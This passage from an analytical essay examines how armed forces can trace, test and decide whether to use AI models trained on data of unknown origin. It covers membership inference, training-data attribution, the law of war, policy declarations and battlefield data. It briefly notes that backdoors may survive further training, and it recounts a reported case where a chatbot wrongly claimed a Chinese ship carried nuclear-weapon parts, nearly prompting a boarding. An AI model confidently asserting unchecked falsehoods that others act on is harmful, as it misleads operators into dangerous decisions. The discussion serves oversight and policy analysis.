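If nobody kept a record, an investigator can recover part of the history from the files. Photographs often contain the date, the camera model and sometimes the location, although brokers may remove these details and anyone can edit them. Comparing the files with well-known public datasets may identify some as copies. The NSA also suggests filling in missing details from reference data and trusted third parties. The record should mark these entries as inferences.

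An investigator who has only the finished model cannot examine the training files, but can use membership inference to test whether a particular item was among them. Models tend to give the correct label a higher probability on examples they were trained on. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, its loss (the negative natural logarithm of that probability) is about 0.05, while at 0.7 it is about 0.36. An unusually low loss therefore suggests that the picture was in the training data, although the picture may just be easy to classify. A stronger method trains many comparison models, some with the picture and some without, and checks which group the suspect model resembles. This requires a lot of computing power and data similar to the developer's.

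The method tends to work best on small models that were trained on the same examples many times. Large language models are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so each text leaves a fainter trace.

Error rates matter here as much as they do for backdoor scanners. A hypothetical test might flag 20 percent of pictures from the training data and 1 percent of other pictures. If a picture has a 1 percent chance of having been in the training data, a flag raises that chance to only about 17 percent. If the test does not flag the picture, the investigator learns very little, because the test misses 80 percent of training pictures.

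Testing a whole source is more promising. If the developer had trained on all 6,000 photographs from source 17, the test would flag about 1,200 of them, compared with about 60 if it had used none. But the figure of 60 holds only if source 17's pictures are as easy for the model as the ones that produced the 1 percent rate. To check this, the investigator needs similar pictures that the developer could not have used, such as ones source 17 took after training ended.

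A collector can avoid this problem by choosing one of 1,000 meaningless phrases at random and inserting it in several places in a set of documents before releasing them. A model that was not trained on the documents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning that phrase a higher probability than the other 999. This helps collectors find out who used their data, but it does not help a buyer whose supplier inserted no such phrase. Membership inference also requires candidate data to test, so it cannot produce a list of unknown sources.

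Training-data attribution starts from something the model did and estimates which training examples caused it. For a source s and an output z, one natural measure of influence is

I(s, z) = L₋ₛ(z) − L(z)

where L(z) is the penalty on that output for the model trained on everything, and L₋ₛ(z) is the penalty for a model trained without s. Suppose model C gives a snow groomer a 0.8 probability of being a tank, and a version trained without source 17 gives it 0.1. The penalties on "tank" are 0.22 and 2.30, so source 17's influence is about 2.08. If removing any other source barely changes the penalty, the army has probably found the culprit.

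This takes 40 extra training runs, or 200 if the army repeats each one five times to average out random differences. Doing the same for single photographs would take at least 200,000 runs. Faster methods avoid retraining by estimating how each example would have shifted the model's adjustable numbers, but they can identify the wrong example. All these methods need the training data, so a buyer cannot use them on a model whose data are undisclosed. Even when a method identifies the right file, the army cannot trace it to its source unless somebody recorded where it came from.

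### Secrecy and cleared auditors

A complete record would also be useful to an enemy. Entries for drone footage show where the force was looking and when, and the list of versions shows which vehicles and seasons rarely appear in its models' training data. Companies have their own reasons to withhold information. In its October letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to proposals that would give the government broad rights in contractors' technical data unless the contractors prove otherwise.

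Bynum proposes that the Pentagon issue guidance on storing bills of materials in central repositories with strict access controls. A central repository would make recalls faster, but anyone who broke into it could learn the suppliers of every AI system at once.

The record can be split so that the army holds a list linking each photograph to a numbered source, while the broker keeps the names and details in a sealed part. The army can then withdraw everything from source 17 without learning that source 17 is an insurer. Singh and colleagues note that the law usually requires information about who was involved and broadly what happened to the data, and seldom every internal detail.

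Source numbers alone are not enough to judge what the labels meant or whether an enemy could have reached the source. They can also hide a shared origin. If one broker sells an insurer's pictures as "source 17" and another sells the same insurer's pictures as "source 4", a recall of source 17 will miss the second broker's pictures.

An auditor with security clearance could open the sealed part and compare both brokers' lists. The army should ask for a hash of each sealed entry at delivery, so that the auditor can later tell whether a broker rewrote an entry after a fault came to light. The broker should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, the army could work out a sealed name by hashing the name of every insurer in the country and looking for a match.

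Few people have both the clearance and the technical skill for this work. Courts and allies would see only the auditor's conclusion, and an auditor employed by the ministry that wants the system has a reason to be lenient. A second auditor from another body, drawing a separate random sample, would make the conclusion easier to trust. The broker should also deposit a copy of the sealed part with a third party. Otherwise, if the broker goes out of business before anyone notices the snow groomers, nobody will be able to find out who source 17 was.

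## Deciding whether to use data of unknown origin

Suppose the army has traced what it could, relabelled a sample, tested its vehicle classifier on local photographs and scanned it for backdoors, but still doesn't know where a third of the training data came from. Someone has to decide whether to use the classifier anyway. The army could:

- accept the classifier for the use its developers intended;
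- accept it for limited uses, such as sorting old footage, or only in places where the army has tested it;
- replace the doubtful data and retrain;
- train a separate military model on data it controls; or
- refuse the classifier and keep its present method.

Refusing to use data of unknown origin also carries risks, because the present method makes mistakes too. Analysts who identify vehicles by eye, for example, learned from thousands of pictures that nobody documented, and the army may never have measured their error rate. But analysts can explain their judgments, and they tend to make different mistakes from one another. Every copy of a classifier makes the same mistakes, so one fault in its training data can affect every unit at once.

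### How the choice depends on the use

The data's missing history matters more when an error would do great harm, when nobody is likely to notice it, and when the force cannot test the system without the supplier's help. Three common kinds of system differ widely in all three respects.

| | Maintenance prediction | Document search | Target identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of an error | A part replaced too early, or a breakdown | Wasted time, or a decision made without an important report | An attack on civilians, or an enemy who goes unseen |
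| Chance of noticing it | High, since breakdowns are obvious and mechanics can inspect removed parts | High for a wrong passage, low for a document that never appears | Often low, especially if nobody visits the site afterwards |
| Independent tests | Years of the force's own repair logs | Questions about the force's own archive with known answers | Few local pictures, fewer rare cases, and an enemy who adapts |

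A maintenance model predicts which parts will soon fail. A force can test one by withholding last year's repair logs from the developer and counting how many of that year's breakdowns the model would have predicted. It can then let the model add inspections to the normal schedule but never cancel one. Each truck still gets at least the inspections it had before, even if the training data is flawed, and the likely harm is some wasted work. A saboteur could try to swamp the workshops with false alarms, but mechanics who kept removing sound parts would probably notice within weeks. A force can therefore reasonably accept a maintenance model trained on data of unknown origin, provided the model can only add inspections. A model that could cancel inspections on helicopters could cause a crash.

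Mechanics have to examine some of the parts they remove. A part removed early can no longer fail in the truck, so without that check a false alarm would look like a prevented breakdown.

Errors in document search are also fairly easy to limit. The force can require the system to show the original passages so that readers can check them. Documents that the system misses are harder to notice, but testers can write 200 questions whose answers they have already found in the archive and count how many the system fails to find. Some of the answers should come from old, badly scanned or foreign-language documents, which a model trained mostly on clean English web pages may handle poorly.

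Target identification is the hard case. An operator can check each identification, but the check helps only to the extent that the operator can catch errors. Suppose a search system and a target classifier are each wrong 2 percent of the time. A reader who opens the original document might catch 90 percent of the search system's errors, which leaves 2 wrong answers in every 1,000. An operator with ten seconds and the same blurred picture the classifier received might catch only 30 percent of its errors, which leaves 14 wrong identifications in every 1,000. The check is much stronger if the operator has other information, such as a second sensor or a report from someone nearby.

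### What the law of war requires

Most of the relevant law is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not joined it, but accepts the basic rule of distinction as binding on everyone. No rule in the treaty mentions training data, but several affect what a force has to know about a system.

Under the rule of distinction, the Protocol also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one.

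Software often reports uncertainty as a probability, which depends partly on how common each kind of case was in its training data. Suppose half the trucks in a classifier's training data were armed, and the classifier gives a truck a 0.9 probability of being armed, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 2 percent of trucks in the place of use are armed, the odds become 9 × 2/98, or about 0.18 to 1, which is a probability of about 16 percent. This assumes that the classifier's probabilities were accurate for its own dataset, and that armed trucks look the same in both places, as do unarmed trucks. A commander who attacked the truck because 0.9 seemed nearly certain would probably be attacking an unarmed one.

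This correction requires knowing the share of armed trucks in the training data, and a supplier without records may not know it. The force can instead compare the classifier's probabilities with the correct labels for its own local photographs and adjust the probabilities accordingly. Until the force has used one of these methods, the probability on the screen is weak evidence of how much doubt there is in law.

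The duty of precautions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. States generally take "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. A commander a few minutes from an attack cannot trace a dataset, but can check the target with a second camera. Tracing has to happen earlier, when the state buys or reviews the system, and the commander needs to know which data could not be traced.

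Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States carries out such reviews as a matter of policy. The duty clearly covers missile guidance software but not a program that schedules truck repairs. Lawyers disagree about programs that only recommend targets to a person. A cautious state would review those too, since a recommendation can determine who gets attacked.

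### What a reviewer can conclude

Training data of unknown origin do not by themselves make a weapon unlawful, because the legal review assesses the weapon's use. The CIGI paper by Afina and Grand-Clément is right that a force without records of its data will find it harder to show compliance with the principle of distinction. For a narrow use, though, test results can make up for much of the missing documentation.

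If the reviewer has 600 independently taken photographs of civilian vehicles from the place of use, and the classifier mistakes none of them for a military vehicle, the reviewer can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate there is below 0.5 percent (0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Drones that film 20,000 civilian vehicles a month could still produce up to 100 false identifications. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on what happens to a vehicle after the classifier marks it as military.

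The reviewer cannot conclude from this test that the classifier works in another season or region, or that it has no backdoor. If the classifier makes an error, the reviewer may be unable to tell whether a few bad labels or a whole faulty source caused it. The approval should therefore state its limits. For example, it might allow only one version of the classifier, used in daylight on open ground in the two valleys the army has photographed, until the end of March, and with a second sensor confirming each target. Commanders need to see these limits because they will be tempted to use the classifier outside them.

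If the force has too few test pictures even for a narrow approval, the reviewer has no basis for saying that the system can distinguish civilians from combatants. The reviewer is then right to refuse approval for target identification, at least until someone collects more pictures.

### What states have promised on data sources

Many governments have endorsed something close to traceability. The 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which began as an American initiative, calls on states to develop military AI with data sources and documentation that their own defence personnel can understand and audit. It also repeats that military uses of AI must comply with international humanitarian law. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) points out that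 the declaration's measures are "non-legally binding guidelines". By late November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the declaration (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*).

Under the declaration, only a state's own personnel need to be able to audit the sources, so the state does not have to reveal them to the public or its enemies. A purchased dataset could meet that standard if the broker opened its records to a cleared auditor. A commercial foundation model probably fails it if the developer will not tell military customers what the model was trained on, because those customers then cannot identify the sources to audit. On a strict reading, the 47 states have endorsed a standard that many commercial models do not meet. But the declaration provides for no inspectors or penalties, so a state that endorses it can still buy those models.

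The Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), an expert body that the Netherlands set up after a 2023 summit in The Hague, published *Responsible by Design* in 2025. The report's central recommendation is to build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the design stage and apply them throughout its life. For training data, this would mean asking where data comes from before collecting or buying it. This is sound advice for new systems, but it does little to help a force that is considering a model that has already been trained.

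The EU's AI Act is much more specific about data. For high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, it will require developers to manage and document where their training data came from, how they collected and labelled them, and the assumptions behind them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors for the intended purpose. Developers must also consider where people will use the system.

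The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a company that builds a vehicle classifier only for an army has no duties under the Act's data rules. The rules can apply if the company sells the same software for civilian use, or if the police later take it over from the army. The EU considers international law the better framework for military AI, but international law has no comparable rule on data. The Act therefore requires better-documented data for a program that screens job applicants than for one that picks out targets. An army can still copy the Act's data rules into its own contracts.

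### Battlefield data as a replacement

A force that cannot trace outside data could replace them with data from its own operations. Kot, Nebe and Taddeo (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence*, define battlefield data as data collected within or about the activities, conditions and enemy operations of a battle. Their definition covers terrain and weather, the movements of combatants, electronic warfare, supply and the performance of equipment. Battlefield data can include records that few commercial datasets contain, such as drone flight logs that show when enemy jamming disturbed the link to the operator. Developers can use these logs to build drones that cope better with jamming.

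Kot and colleagues argue that training on such varied data makes AI more robust. This is plausible because the data come from conditions much like those in which the AI will be used. But they base their recommendations on a policy review, existing data systems and ethical principles, not on comparisons between trained models.

A force usually knows who collected its battlefield data and when, but the data can still be a biased selection. Suppose drones make 1,000 flights, enemy jamming affects 300 of them, and 200 of those end in crashes in which the logs are lost. Only 100 of the remaining 800 logs, or 12.5 percent, record jamming, although it affected 30 percent of the flights, and the missing logs come from the worst cases. Labels can be doubtful too. A crew that films a burning vehicle at night may record it as a tank because it had orders to find tanks, and nobody may get close enough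 to check.

The force may not even control its own battlefield data. It could, for example, have to negotiate with a manufacturer for the records of drones it lost in battle. Kot and colleagues reviewed the policies of NATO and eight Western countries. All of them recognise the value of battlefield data, but only Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States have published policies to control them, and only the United States has policies for using them to develop AI. The American policies are limited by the government's weak rights over data. The government gets unlimited rights to a product's technical data only if public money paid for all of the product's development, and the Pentagon often cannot access data from systems that it subscribes to or helped to build. The British Ministry of Defence has also admitted that suppliers and other outside parties hold a large amount of its data.

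Kot and colleagues want defence organisations to take over this role from companies. They describe battlefield data as an artificial "club good". One developer can use the data without depleting them, so friendly developers can share them with little loss, but their value falls if the enemy gets them too. Kot and colleagues therefore want a defence ministry to manage the club by deciding who may join, setting standards for formats and descriptions, checking quality and penalising misuse. They would also treat live tactical data differently from the older collections that developers use for training.

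Kot and colleagues propose making tests on battlefield data compulsory before a force adopts an AI system, which may matter most for data of unknown origin. With a shared test collection, a ministry could compare models whose developers disclose nothing. But Kot and colleagues also want to give all relevant contractors access to battlefield data for development, and a contractor that has trained on the test pictures will get an inflated score. The ministry would have to withhold some data from contractors, preferably all the data from certain battles or regions. A single mislabelled batch in the shared pool could also end up in every contractor's model.

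They prefer a federated system to one central store. Each part of the force would keep and manage its own data under common standards. This should help with traceability, because the people who know how the data came about stay responsible for them. It also means that a thief couldn't steal all the data from one place. But the system depends on every branch describing its data properly, and Kot and colleagues report that parts of the US defence department still use their own vocabularies for data.

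They concede that their plan would be expensive at first and that companies may resist losing their claims to the data. They answer that companies would benefit in return, because the state would pay for collection and smaller firms would gain access to data they cannot collect themselves. That could well persuade a start-up, but a company that already holds years of combat records has much less to gain.

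Ukraine has moved further towards such a club than most states. In January 2026 Brave1, the state body behind its drone market, opened the Brave1 Dataroom, a secure environment where approved Ukrainian developers train and test models on war data. It is first being used for finding and intercepting enemy drones in the air. The project gives the state more control over access, but it also makes the state depend on the American company Palantir, which supplies the software. Kot and colleagues include dependence on a foreign supplier among the dangers they describe.

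Another force would still have to check whether such data suit its own use. Thermal images of drones against a winter sky over Ukraine may do little to help a classifier identify vehicles in a desert.

Battlefield data also include information about people who never agreed to its use in training. Kot and colleagues mention faces, fingerprints and DNA, and warn of "data creep", in which better analysis tools encourage a force to collect more and more data. A force that replaces scraped web images with its own surveillance footage may gain good provenance but take on serious duties towards the civilians it shows. Kot and colleagues want clear rules on purpose, access and oversight, and want collection limited to what is necessary and proportionate.

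### Training a separate military model

A force with enough battlefield data could train its own model on that data alone. This is roughly what Khlaaf and colleagues have in mind when they suggest separating military AI from commercial foundation models. It is realistic for some tasks, such as classifying vehicles, which might take a few hundred thousand labelled photographs that a large force could collect and record properly.

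A language model needs far more data. At 20 tokens per parameter, the usual ratio in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens, or 52 million military reports if the average report has 5,000 tokens. A force could train a smaller model or add outside text, but the smaller model would probably be worse at general tasks, and the outside text would bring back the problem of origin.

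In March 2026, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* relayed an MIT Technology Review report that cited an American defence official. According to that report, the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data. Models already in use on classified networks could read such data to answer questions but did not learn from it.

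A copy of the company's model would be trained on the classified data in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see them only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon planned to begin with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed. The report described plans under discussion, so it would be wrong to count the programme as operating unless the Pentagon confirms that classified training has begun.

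Even if the plan succeeds, it will not produce the separate military model that Khlaaf and colleagues want. The copy would start from a commercial model and keep whatever that model had learned from its undisclosed data, including any backdoor that survived the further training. The Pentagon would have excellent records of the further training but possibly none of the original training. The plan addresses a different weakness, which is that commercial models were trained on very little of the material that military analysts work with.

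Training a model on surveillance reports also creates a new risk, because someone cleared to use the model but not to read the reports might be able to extract their contents. The Pentagon could limit each model to people cleared for everything in its training data, but then fewer people could use it, and the Pentagon would need careful lineage records to determine who qualified. Letting a model look up classified documents when needed, instead of training it on them, avoids much of this problem, because the system can check each user's permission before opening a file.

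### The argument from speed

All of this takes time, and the strongest argument against it is that an enemy will not wait. On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued three memoranda setting out an "AI-first" agenda, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The Department of War's AI strategy memorandum (2026) starts from the policy of maintaining and increasing American dominance in AI. It calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The memorandum treats the time it takes to field and improve AI as decisive, and Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* adds that the strategy treats delay as a strategic risk.

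There are strong reasons to field a system before the origin of its training data is fully known. Soldiers die while a useful system waits for approval, and nobody investigates the deaths it would have prevented. Commercial models change so fast that a six-month audit may end up assessing a version nobody uses any more. Even a complete record of the data's origin would miss many important faults, some of which would show up within a few weeks of real use. If the enemy fields a new drone every month, a detector that takes a year to approve will be out of date when it enters service.

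The present method can also fail terribly. In late February 2026, during the war with Iran, an American missile strike on a school killed an estimated 120 children. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, investigators' two central findings were a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that did not share information. A good search tool, even one trained on imperfect data, might have shown that note to the people who chose the target. But American forces reportedly used AI to select targets on a large scale in the same war, so fast adoption did not prevent the failure.

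A simple calculation shows how far the argument goes. Let b be the number of lives a system saves each month and T the length of a check in months. Let q be the probability that the check finds a serious fault, and H the number of lives the fault would otherwise cost before someone noticed it. Looking only at lives, it is better to wait for the check if

qH > bT

Suppose a drone detector would save 10 lives a month, and a check has a 5 percent chance of finding a fault that would lead to 200 deaths. The check then saves 10 lives on average. If the check means tracing the whole dataset for six months, the delay would lead to 60 deaths, so the force should not wait. Three days of testing on local pictures would lead to only one, so in that case the force should test first.

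The case for speed is therefore weaker the shorter the checks are and the more often they find faults. The force can also start tracing the data while the detector is in limited use, in which case b is zero or close to it for the delay that tracing causes. H is small, and fast release leads to fast learning, only if someone notices faults quickly. Mechanics will soon notice a bad maintenance model, but a force may never learn that its classifier mistook a farmer's lorry for a military one, particularly if it counts every destroyed vehicle as a success.

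The calculation treats all lives as interchangeable, which the law of war does not allow. A commander may not skip a feasible check on whether people are civilians, even if the time saved would protect more soldiers. But delay and danger do affect whether a check legally counts as feasible.

The Pentagon strategy's Barrier Removal Board is more worrying than its general emphasis on speed. GovCIO Media reports that the board will meet every month and can waive any requirement that slows the delivery of AI, unless a statute imposes it. No American law clearly requires a supplier to state where its training data came from, so the board could waive a contract office's demand for such records. The American review of new weapons also rests mainly on department policy. Read literally, the board's authority would let it waive parts of that review too, although the principle of distinction would still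 bind the military. A better rule would let the board waive a check only after someone had estimated how long it takes and how often it finds a fault.

### The Chinese ship

A reported incident from the spring of 2026 shows what a short check can achieve. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported it in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September. Other news outlets retold CNN's report, including The Straits Times in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), so their articles do not independently confirm it. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command involved responded to its questions, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*.

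During the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot information about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, drawn from classified signals intelligence and open sources, including details of the ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly answered that the ship carried parts for making nuclear weapons. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote this up as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. One source told CNN that it had "almost started a war". American forces prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found the mistake.

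This incident concerns data that an analyst gave to an already trained model during an operation. The published accounts do not show that the model's training data was faulty. A chatbot can misread a manifest even if its training data is perfectly documented, because such models sometimes state falsehoods confidently. The accounts also do not establish which model was used. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that it may have been a commercial product or a government one, and quotes a former official who described the internal tools as mostly copies of commercial ones.

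This case bears on whether to accept a system for limited uses. Reading a manifest resembles document search, where an error usually wastes some time, but the chatbot's answer became far more dangerous once others planned an armed operation around it. If a force approves a chatbot for searching documents, the approval should no longer apply when someone wants to use its answer to choose a target or a ship to board, and a person should then have to check the manifest itself.

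The people who received the report also needed to know how it was produced. Officials learned only shortly before the boarding that the chatbot had been used. In a few seconds, the analyst could have added a line at the top stating that AI had identified the cargo and that nobody had yet checked the identification against the manifest. Some intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI puts analysts under pressure to produce and share reports faster, which makes them less likely to add such a line unless the force requires it.
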